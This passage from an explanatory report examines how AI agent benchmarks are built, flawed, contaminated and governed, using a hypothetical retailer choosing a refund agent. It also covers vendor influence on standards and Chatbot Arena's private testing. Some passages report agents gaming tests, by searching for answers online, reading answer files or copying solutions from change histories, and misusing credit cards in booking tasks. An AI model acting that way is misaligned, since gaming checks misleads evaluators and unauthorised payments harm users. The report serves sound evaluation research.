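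In July, after a meeting in Seoul, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published fuller advice for outside evaluators. Its *Best Practice* builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the initial draft. Methods that CAISI developed with US companies therefore entered international guidance before NIST finished revising them. A civil society group that commented on the American draft in March may have been too late to influence the international list. Much of the advice is ordinary good science, and its early adoption doesn't make the methods wrong.

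The network left agent evaluations out of scope. It explains that many of its practices also apply to agents, but that agents raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and the setup of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which a tester runs an agent. It refers evaluators with these questions to AI 800-2, to a protocol from the evaluation group METR, and to academic work, including Princeton's research on reliability. It does not refer them to MLCommons' ladder, so the work that began at the 2025 summit hasn't yet entered this part of the official guidance. The network does, however, recommend Moonshot, testing software from the AI Verify Foundation, one of the summit's hosts, as an example of a good evaluation tool.

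The retailer could still use some of the advice. The network recommends splitting test cases into separate sets, so that nobody tunes a system on the cases that will decide its final score. Its rule of thumb is to use 70% to 80% of the cases for tuning and keep the rest for the final test, though it says the number of cases usually matters more than these percentages. With 100 recorded refund requests, the retailer might keep 25 for the final test. If the agent handled 20 of those correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 91%, so the retailer would need many more cases before it let the agent work alone.

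The network also advises evaluators to run each item several times, keep complete logs and read the transcripts for signs of cheating. It doesn't specify which harness an agent should run in, how many failures in a row should disqualify it, or which actions should count as a failure even when the final result is correct. AI 800-2 offers some guidance on method, but it is voluntary and unfinished. For now, each consortium, vendor or private evaluator makes these choices for its own test.

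Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers who did the reliability work, told AP there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for tasks like booking a flight.

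## Whether the tests predict how agents perform in production

Without a standard process, the retailer has to use existing test scores. These scores help it choose a refund agent only if agents that score well also make fewer mistakes in the shop. Researchers have found many faults in the tests, but almost nobody has compared the scores with how agents performed after deployment.

### Three kinds of validity

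A test is valid if it measures what people use it to measure. An agent benchmark has to meet three separate conditions:

| Kind of validity | What it requires | How a refund test could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | An agent can complete the task only if it has the skill in question | The right answer is in a file that the agent can open |
| Outcome validity | The score reflects whether the agent really succeeded | The scoring program accepts a blank reply |
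| Predictive validity | Agents that score well also do well at work | The simulated customers explain themselves clearly and the real ones don't |

A benchmark's builders can check task and outcome validity by inspecting the tasks and trajectories, but they need records from companies that use the agents to check predictive validity.

*Measuring what matters*, the Oxford Internet Institute's review of language-model benchmarks, found that roughly half test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" without a clear, uncontested definition. A correct refund is easier to define than reasoning, but "good customer service" also lacks such a definition.

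### What the audits found

*Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines for people who build these tests. It reported that faults in benchmarks could overstate or understate agents' performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so an agent that succeeds on 30% of tasks could score 60%.

One of the paper's examples was τ-bench, which counted empty responses as successes. If a customer asks for something the shop's policy forbids, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing can pass. The paper also applied its checklist to CVE-Bench, a hacking test with complicated scoring, and reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

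Sierra has since merged outsiders' corrections into τ-bench's tasks, though *J-tau* still found faulty tasks in October 2026. A buyer can check any benchmark for the empty-response fault by running an agent that does nothing, because any points it receives are unearned.

A benchmark with sound scoring may still leave out what a particular buyer needs to know. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, screened more than 1,300 papers for benchmarks that a government office could rely on. They wanted a benchmark to do the following:

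- test meaningful tasks that depend on one another, as the steps of a real process do
- use realistic tasks and data
- cover work that public bodies do, or work under the same legal and procedural requirements
- report what the agent costs to run
- report whether it treats different groups of people fairly

No benchmark did all of this. About 21% of the papers reported cost, 2% reported fairness, and only one reported both. A shop needs these figures too, because an agent isn't worth using if it takes $6 of computing to process a $5 refund.

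Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to classify the papers and compared its labels with their own on a sample of 54. They argue that their conclusion holds because the model was generally more likely than the human reviewers to mark a criterion as met. That is true for realism, but the model marked only 15% of the sample as relevant to the public sector, compared with 24% for the reviewers. It may therefore have missed some relevant benchmarks. The main finding probably still holds, because the model agreed well with the reviewers about cost and fairness, and those two criteria alone exclude almost all the benchmarks.

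Papers also leave out details that readers need to interpret a score. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored 12 well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, while the four on older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. None of the eight disclosed what it cost to run the models. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the averages are rough.

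The newest advice on building agent benchmarks came out in December 2026. In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) argues that tasks should have real business value, that experts in the work should write or specify them, and that results should show where an agent fails, not just its average score. The paper draws on experience building benchmarks and uses a software test and a management-consulting test as examples. Its advice would bring more work to companies that supply expert-written tasks, but it also addresses a real weakness, since the maturity ladder had no author from an airline or a retailer.

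Steunebrink also wants tasks to be about as hard as the best agents can manage. This helps developers, because a test that every agent passes can't show them which is better. It is less helpful to the retailer, whose refund requests are mostly routine. An agent's error rate will be far higher on unusually hard cases than in the shop, and it won't show whether the agent gets easy refunds right 99% or 99.9% of the time.

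### Contamination and exploitable scoring

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or answers appear in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce the solution to a task it couldn't otherwise solve. Benchmarks made from public material are especially prone to contamination, because developers collect much of their training data from the same sources.

Agents can also find the answers during the test, because they can open files and search the web. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports on 21,730 runs of nine models across nine benchmarks. The logs showed agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. In flight-booking tasks, some agents misused credit cards, which a buyer would want to know but a success rate doesn't show.

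Careful researchers can miss such openings. The Princeton group that includes Rabanser and Kapoor tests agents' reliability with GAIA, a set of questions that often require web browsing. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes several ways the group's agent could reach the answers. The file that held each question also held the answer, and the agent had access to the folder. The names of other folders revealed which benchmark it was taking, and copies of the answers were online. The researchers removed the answers from the files, hid the benchmark's name and blocked the common online copies, but an agent could still find a copy they don't know about.

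### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

MLPerf uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, in one of its accuracy checks. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having experts remove faulty problems from an earlier benchmark, and many developers then quoted their scores on it when launching models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting these scores, and it advised other developers to stop too.

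One reason was that the tests rejected correct work. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the agent to build.

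About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If none of them can be solved fairly, an agent that doesn't cheat can't score much above 84%. The best score was already 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit, so the benchmark had little room left to measure real improvement. OpenAI chose problems that were hard for o3, so the audit couldn't show how many easier problems have the opposite fault, tests that accept a wrong repair. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist had already reported that SWE-bench Verified used too few test cases.

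The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. Each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks.

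OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, covered the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. By either estimate, expert review had failed twice in two years to produce a clean coding benchmark.

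Other organisations still use SWE-bench Verified. The research group Epoch AI keeps it on its website but labels it "Flawed" (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). MLPerf's agent test, which launched five months after OpenAI's announcement, uses it only to check that a vendor hasn't damaged a model while making it run faster. The fast version and the reference version were trained on the same data, and both will fail most of the faulty problems, so the faults have little effect on the comparison.

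These flaws don't cancel out entirely. A model that remembers a repair might still produce it after a vendor has cut its reasoning short, so the check would miss some of the loss in performance. MLCommons could reduce this risk by removing the problems that auditors have found faulty and adding recent repairs that the models can't have seen. In the meantime, buyers should treat a pass as evidence that the fast version performs about as well as the reference, but they shouldn't use the score to judge how well the agent programs.

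### Measuring reliability

An agent can earn an accurate score on a fair test and still be hard to trust at work, because an average success rate leaves out how it fails. Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four further measures from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long needed more than one number:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
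- Robustness is whether it copes when a system times out, data arrives in a different format or someone words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

The group's tracker now covers 15 agents on τ-bench and GAIA. The newest models with results are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It has no results yet for current leaders such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87 out of 1. The most accurate agent isn't the most reliable. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than earlier models from the same companies but no more reliable.

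Part of the difference comes from how Princeton University calculates the scores. For each task, consistency of results is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds in all five runs or fails all five scores 1, while one that succeeds in three of the five scores 0.04. If an agent that never managed a certain refund learns to do it three times out of five, its accuracy rises by 60 points and its consistency falls from 1 to 0.04. The new agent is harder to predict, but most shops would still prefer it to the old one if staff check its work. Robustness scores also had little room to rise, since even the lowest was 0.84. Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but the two scales aren't comparable enough to show how much more slowly. Pass^k suits a buyer who wants to give credit only for repeated success.

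The formula corrects an earlier version that scored a task as zero whenever an agent's results on it varied at all, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. Four outside readers were able to notice the mistake because the researchers had published their method.

The predictability results matter most to a shop that wants its agent to pass difficult cases to staff. Suppose an agent gets 80% of refunds right and reports 80% confidence every time. Its confidence is correct on average, but it doesn't help staff decide which refunds to check. The tracker also measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best agent scored 0.75, meaning it would be more confident about a randomly chosen success than a randomly chosen failure about three times in four. The most accurate agent scored only 0.54.

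A faulty benchmark badly distorts this measure, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that predictability improved for almost all agents after the researchers removed τ-bench tasks with known errors.

In the same comment, the researchers urged NIST to treat reliability as an objective of its own, alongside capability. They recommended that evaluators run each task several times, reword requests, introduce faults on purpose and ask the agent how confident it is. They said reports should include the worst outcomes as well as the average, and should state whether the agent will work alone or under supervision. They also want evaluators to release transcripts, because accuracy scores alone would not have revealed the wrong charges and refunds on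 τ-bench. These steps would help the retailer, but running each task five times under four conditions takes 20 times as much work as running it once. The tracker's overall reliability score leaves out safety, so a buyer has to look that up separately.

### Do results carry over?

Researchers have some evidence on whether a score on one test predicts a score on another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) examines a competition in which 149 teams built agents for maintaining industrial equipment. Teams could see their rank on a public set of tasks, and the organisers then ranked entries on a hidden set. A rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order).

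The correlation for planning the work was 0.69 among 20 teams, so the public ranking was a useful guide, although average scores fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks. The correlation for carrying out the work was −0.13 among 13 teams. With so few teams, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45, so this result doesn't show that public ranks are worthless. Patel and colleagues also cite a comparison of six benchmarks, in which the correlations between agents' ranks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

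Ordinary changes to the tasks can sharply lower an agent's success rate. In another study they describe, an agent that used specialised tools to diagnose machinery faults succeeded on 84.1% of tasks involving bearings but only 42.7% of those involving motors. When the researchers replaced precise requests with the vaguer kind that operators write, success fell from 80.6% to 48.6%. Customers' refund requests are probably at least as vague as those from operators.

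Benchmark developers often acknowledge this gap. *MLOps-Bench* (2026) uses 31 public software projects to test agents on the engineering work around machine-learning systems. It warns that its tasks can be more explicit and self-contained than real requests, and that no finite set of tests can cover everything that might go wrong in production.

All of this evidence compares tests with other tests. Patel and colleagues write early in their paper that overall scores don't predict what an operator would see in deployment, but they later acknowledge that they have no data connecting rankings to real outcomes, such as how often operators overrule the agent. The later statement is more accurate. Nobody appears to have published a study showing whether scores on a shared agent benchmark predict error rates, incidents or cancelled projects after deployment.

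*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which proposes a framework for evaluating business agents, cites research from Amazon's cloud division for a 37% drop in performance from lab to production. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't tell a buyer which agent to choose. If every agent lost 37%, they would rank the same in production as in the lab.

A randomised trial by METR comes closer to a real workplace. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, reports that software developers in the trial took longer to finish their tasks when they used AI tools, although people had expected the opposite. The trial measured people working with tools from early 2025, so it provides little evidence of how today's agents perform alone. But it shows that a company can't work out how a tool will affect its business from what the tool can do in a test.

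### A study that would test the prediction

A study of predictive validity would need agents with scores from before deployment and shops willing to record what happened afterwards. For refund agents, it could work like this:

1. An independent team runs the shared benchmark several times on the exact model and harness that each shop plans to use. It locks away the scores, so that nobody can later pick the benchmark that happened to fit.
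2. Each shop runs its own acceptance test on the same agent, for example with 500 past refund requests and its real policies.
3. The agents work for three months. Every shop counts wrong refunds, unauthorised actions and cases that staff had to take over, using the same definitions, and reports whether it withdrew the agent.
4. The team checks how well the benchmark and the acceptance test each predicted these outcomes, and whether the benchmark adds anything once the acceptance result is known.

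Shops couldn't count the mistakes from complaints, because customers who are refunded too much have little reason to call. Staff would have to check a random sample of refunds. If the true error rate were 10%, a sample of 1,000 would give an estimate accurate to within about two percentage points.

Shops also tend to deploy only agents that did well in tests. If every agent in the study scored between 85% and 90%, the benchmark would seem to predict very little, even if it was good at identifying very weak agents. To avoid this, the study could include weaker agents that run in the background and propose refunds, while a person makes each decision. Each shop could also assign requests at random to two or more agents, since otherwise an agent might look bad only because its shop gets harder cases.

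The study would need many products as well as many shops. Researchers would need about 29 products for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between scores and outcomes, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Vendors would have to freeze their versions for three months, or the researchers would have to treat each update as a new product.

The fourth step matters because a buyer's own test may be the better guide. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) argues that a team learns more from its own tasks and checks than from a vendor's benchmark, because it controls them, keeps the records and can rerun them whenever the model or its settings change. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it against production results either, and the paper warns that its method doesn't certify an agent as ready for production. If acceptance tests predicted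 errors well and the benchmark added nothing, shops could use public scores to draw up a shortlist and then concentrate on testing their own cases. If the benchmark improved those predictions, small shops that can't afford a large acceptance test would benefit most.

Chen and colleagues call the lack of input from real workplaces a critical gap and ask deployers to help fill it. MLCommons is well placed to organise such a study, since its financial group already includes banks that would keep these records anyway. The banks would have to share their agents' mistakes with outsiders, and the vendors would have to accept that their products might do worse in the workplace than in the test.

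## How far vendors steer the agenda

Vendors fund, chair and supply data to the groups that could organise such a study, so they would help decide whether anyone runs it. Whether this should worry the retailer depends on how vendors use that influence.

Suppose a vendor's engineer joins a group that is writing a test of how AI agents handle refunds. Attending meetings and drafting tasks is participation. If the group adds a check for duplicate refunds because she argued for it, she has influence, which here benefits retailers. If the group drops the check because her company's agent keeps failing it, and retailers then buy agents that pay customers twice, the result is capture, meaning that the standards process serves some participants at the expense of the users it should serve.

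A researcher can measure vendors' participation from a group's membership list, but showing that a vendor had influence requires knowing what the group would have written without it. Showing capture also requires evidence that users were worse off.

*Who shapes Web standards?* (2025), a study of the World Wide Web Consortium, describes earlier research that counted editors, group members and messages on mailing lists. Large companies predominated by all these measures, and the study concludes that their interests "likely" shape the standards. That is a reasonable guess, but the counts don't show what the companies changed. A membership list can also overstate participation, since about 21% of the consortium's member organisations took part in no group.

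### Two groups that ended up in court

Two American court cases give examples of proof of capture. The first concerns conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. In 1980, almost all conduit was steel. A company that made plastic conduit asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve it in the National Electrical Code, which many governments adopted as law and many insurers and inspectors followed. One of the association's expert panels agreed, so the proposal needed only a simple majority at the annual meeting.

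Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied alone brought 155, including a sales director's wife. The steel companies paid more than $100,000 for fees and expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell people when to vote. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting to explain their opposition. The vote went against plastic conduit, 394 to 390.

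The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel group had not broken the rules, although it had circumvented them. A jury still found Allied liable under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and awarded $3.8 million, which the law triples. Allied claimed immunity because companies may lobby a government even for anticompetitive purposes, and the code was likely to become law.

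In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that a company has no immunity from antitrust liability when it has an economic interest in a standard and exercises decision-making power over it in a private association of market participants. The ruling covers the harm that the standard itself does in the market. Following the association's rules did not protect Allied, because those rules might not prevent biased decisions.

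The steel companies also had a real safety argument. Scientists had some reason to fear that burning plastic conduit would release toxic fumes in tall buildings, and the jury found that Allied acted partly on a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. The association approved it for low buildings in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. A vendor can distort a standards process while making an honest technical point, so buyers can't rule out capture because the vendor's argument is plausible.

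The second case needed only a few people. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. In 1971, a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won over an important customer with a version that included a time delay. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the committee that interpreted the relevant safety code for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). He and the committee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME whether the code allowed time delays. They expected the letter's wording to produce a negative answer.

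ASME passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote the reply. An ASME employee signed it without checking it, and it went out on ASME's stationery. The reply implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying the device. ASME later told Hydrolevel that the code didn't prohibit time delays, but customers remained reluctant, and Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except its lawsuit, for salvage value.

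The U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) that ASME was liable even if it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court reasoned that the officials had appeared to speak for ASME, and that only ASME could set up safeguards against such abuse. The dissenters warned that triple damages could cripple a non-profit that received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about this one code.

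ASME had meanwhile investigated the affair and cleared its officials, without discovering that the vice president had helped write the original question. His role came out when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975, four years after the letter. The lack of known abuses in a group is therefore weak evidence that there were none, especially if the group deliberates in private, as MLPerf's review committee does.

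### What antitrust law permits

Neither ruling stops competitors from writing standards together. US courts generally judge such work by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The Supreme Court said that private safety standards can help competition when they rest on objective expert judgement and are written under procedures that keep members with a stake in the outcome from biasing them.

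Chip makers may therefore meet to design an agent test, present accurate evidence for the version they prefer and argue hard for it. They may also lobby governments together. But if several of them recruited friendly companies just to vote down a test that favoured a rival's new chip, they would risk the kind of lawsuit Allied faced. Courts are also stricter about agreements to enforce a standard, such as by refusing to deal with companies that don't meet it.

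Groups can reduce their legal risk by registering with the US government. MLCommons files membership notices under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which can limit a successful plaintiff to actual damages instead of triple damages.

Antitrust law works best when an excluded competitor can prove lost sales. It gives the retailer much less protection against a test that is too easy for every vendor, because that test excludes nobody.

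### Six ways to steer a test

Vendors could steer an agent test through at least six channels. The table sets out what an observer would expect to see in each one, and how good the evidence is so far:

| Channel | If vendors' interests dominate | If they don't | Evidence for agent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for the body | Results that hurt funders disappear | The body publishes results that embarrass funders | Payments documented, effect on content not shown |
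| Chairing | Rulings favour the chair's employer | Chairs step aside or rule against their employers | Influence inferred from roles |
| Supplying tasks or data | The supplier does best on its own tasks | Rankings hold when others supply the tasks | Supply documented, advantage untested |
| Choosing the metric | The metric leaves out what vendors would rather hide | Measures that buyers want appear despite objections | Documented in advertising, inferred for the tests themselves |
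| Timing publication | Results come out when they help a vendor sell | All results come out on a date that no vendor controls | Documented |
| Keeping topics off the list | Vendors block topics that buyers ask for | The body publishes refused topics and its reasons | Gaps documented, cause unknown |

Vendors' fees help fund MLCommons, and eight companies have bought guaranteed board seats at the Agentic AI Foundation, so both bodies have a reason to keep their funders happy. Yet the maturity ladder, which employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft helped write, reported that no agent had definitively reached even the first level above research grade. A group that simply protected its funders would be unlikely to publish that. But a poor result for the whole market doesn't hurt any one funder in particular, so MLCommons will face a harder test of its independence when it publishes separate scores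 for its members' products.

The Hydrolevel case shows how much a chair can do by controlling who answers a question. In agent testing, NVIDIA and Intel employees chaired the task force that built MLPerf's agent test, and a Google engineer co-chairs the working group behind the ladder. Because NVIDIA and Intel are rivals, having chairs from both makes it harder to favour either one. No public record appears to show any of these people ruling for or against their employer, so claims about their influence are based on their job titles.

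Vendors' influence through the data they supply is easier to investigate. Workato supplied MLPerf's enterprise workflows but doesn't make chips, so it has little reason to care which system wins, though it benefits if buyers come to see its kind of workflow as typical. NVIDIA generated the coding trajectories and also competes on them. It was able to study them before its rivals could, although nothing published shows that it used this early access to tune its systems. Someone could check for an advantage by recording similar coding sessions with other companies' tools and replaying both sets on the same systems. If NVIDIA's lead shrank on the new recordings, the original data probably helped it. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

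MLPerf's metrics leave out price, which suits companies that sell expensive systems. The omission may have an innocent cause, since costs vary between sites, but the Transaction Processing Performance Council still requires prices for database systems. Callahan argues that Artificial Analysis's original measure, agents per megawatt, would push chip makers towards systems with a lot of fast memory. Any advantage this gave NVIDIA was temporary, because Artificial Analysis replaced the headline measure within months. The clearest case of a vendor choosing a flattering number is in advertising, where NVIDIA picked the minimum speed for its tenfold claim.

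The motives behind publication timing are explicit. Kanter presented publication in time for a launch as a benefit of MLPerf Endpoints, and NVIDIA later advertised a result before its review was complete.

Missing topics are the hardest to interpret. The ladder postpones tests of rare but dangerous uses and of agents that work for the customer. This delay suits companies that want to sell agents soon, but it also saves money on tests. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would need to know which topics people had proposed and why the group turned them down. The retailer could try this on a small scale by publicly proposing a test for duplicate refunds and asking for a written answer.

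### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of vendors benefiting from an evaluator's rules comes from chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns millions of votes into scores. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

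Here A and B are the two models' scores. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, involving 243 models from 42 providers. To find out who was testing unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 contests from the website between January and March 2025 and recorded how the models answered questions about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Providers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

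#### How luck raises the best score

A provider can gain from this even if all its variants are equally good, because each score is partly luck. If the provider tests several identical copies and publishes the best score, then on average:

best score = true score + m × s

Here s is the standard error of each score, and m grows with the number of copies, from 0.56 for two to about 1.5 for ten and about 2.0 for 27.

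Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about plus or minus 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. Publishing the better of two such copies would raise the published score by six points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would raise it by about 22. In a second experiment, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

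Private tests also give vendors data. The researchers received 5.9% of users' requests with one variant on the site and 19.4% with three. They also trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains on other tasks were limited, which suggests that the model had mostly learned what scores well with this audience and on this test.

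#### The operators' reply

Arena, which runs the site, disputed much of this. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies tested more models because they built more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, which employs many of the paper's authors. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Cohere has a stake in the leaderboard as a competitor, and say that Cohere ran no private tests before their experiments. They found no private models from academic laboratories, but this doesn't show that Arena turned any laboratories away.

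Arena is right to question the paper's simulation. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing ten variants would raise the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 would raise it by about 50. Both figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. Arena puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. It also points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. The overlap confirms that luck separated their scores, but a provider that can hide the lower score still starts higher in the rankings.

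Arena and the researchers also disagree about open models' share of the contests, mostly because they define "open" differently. Arena accused the researchers of reporting a share of only 8.8% and said the true figure was 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for models whose developers release everything and another 29.7% for models that people can download but whose developers keep some parts private. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

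Arena also replied that private testing helps providers find their best models. This is a fair defence if providers release the version they tested and voters want the same things as buyers. It is doubtful that voters want the same things as the retailer, because a model that writes the most pleasing answer may still pay the wrong refund.

#### What changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, limit private variants, remove open and closed models at equal rates, choose contests fairly, and list every model removed. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena keeps a public list of retired models. It labels scores from pre-release votes "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. For early releases, the provider must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will sell.

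The two most important requests remain unmet. Providers may still test multiple variants, with no published limit except the system's capacity, and Arena sends them the results privately. Readers still can't see how many variants a provider tested to get a score.

Publishing only the best of several runs would also inflate agents' scores. Suppose a refund agent has an 80% chance of success on each of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. If its vendor ran the test 27 times and published the best result, that score would average about 87%. If a rule required vendors to state how many times they ran a test, the retailer could correct for this.

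### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The most detailed recent evidence on corporate participation in AI standards comes from the European Union. Under its AI Act, companies that follow certain official standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. JTC 21, a committee run by two European standards bodies, is writing these standards for high-risk AI systems. They aren't benchmarks for agents, but many of the same companies are involved in both.

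The committee's membership isn't public, so for *Bias baked in* (2025) the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people who said they were members or whom others named as members. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, or 55% in total. Another 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% came from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees in the group.

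The European Commission gave a different account in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a March 2025 committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two results may be compatible. Campaigners probably missed members who don't advertise their work on LinkedIn, some experts may not have answered the questionnaire, and a consultant could count as "independent" in the questionnaire but as business in the campaigners' count. The Commission says it holds no data on members' employers, so it can't explain the difference.

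Headcounts may be the wrong measure of vendor influence. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Companies with offices in several countries can also join several national delegations. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for a European consumer organisation, described experts who worked for the same company but came from different countries defending each other's comments. This resembles a milder version of Allied Tube's tactics, though neither her account nor the anonymous ones in Corporate Europe Observatory's report show that the practice decided a vote.

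The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, provides better evidence of influence because people can compare its text with the law. A Microsoft employee edited the standard and also became the European editor for the corresponding item. According to an unnamed expert, large American technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt the standard. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

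The companies didn't get what they wanted. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable because it treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and rights. For the retailer, the risk to the organisation is an agent that pays out too much money, while the risks to people might include an agent that wrongly refuses customers from one ethnic group. The expert said that nobody on the international committee had challenged its definition of risk until the European work began. If that is right, nobody had to block the topic, because the people who would have raised it weren't on the committee.

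Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about the Commission's oversight of this process. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on November 25 and found no maladministration. That decision concerns the Commission's conduct and doesn't establish whether companies dominate the committee.

### The case for vendor involvement

Without vendors, there might be no useful agent tests. An independent laboratory can't easily borrow a rack of the newest chips, and it may not know which settings a real operator would use. Xu makes a similar argument about workloads, which Workato supplied without publishing any customer's data. Buyers also can't compare results until vendors adopt a test, and vendors are more likely to adopt one they helped write.

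NVIDIA, Intel and AMD all had people working on MLPerf's agent test, and their rivalry may keep them honest, since each could spot a rule that unfairly favoured another. AMD contrasts this arrangement with evaluations that a single organisation controls and explains poorly. Workato says the trajectories are public, so people who distrust all three companies should be able to inspect them.

The argument about hardware is convincing, but the one about workloads is weaker because Shopify and the volunteers behind SemiAnalysis's coding test have shown that outsiders can supply data. Vendors need to run the tests, but they don't necessarily need to choose the tasks.

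Vendors will object to a flaw in a test if it helps one of their rivals, but they have no reason to expose a flaw that benefits them all. Chip makers might all be content with a test that leaves out price, and agent vendors might all be content with one that doesn't count wrongly refused customers. In the conduit case, competing steel companies united against plastic. Some MLPerf reviewers sell the same chips, so they aren't rivals.

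Open trajectories are useful for seeing what is in a test, but they don't show which workflows the designers rejected or how many private runs preceded a published score. Singh and colleagues could use Chatbot Arena's public data for much of their analysis, but they had to collect their own to find the hidden variants. This required a competitor that had the staff to do the work and a grievance to motivate it. Most buyers lack both the time and the expertise.

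Other interests may go unrepresented. A customer-service worker might want a test to count how many angry customers an agent passes to staff. A shopper would want wrongly refused refunds reported separately from overpayments, because a single error rate doesn't show whether shoppers or the retailer lost money. The retailer might represent them on some points, but it saves money when an agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up.

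### Safeguards

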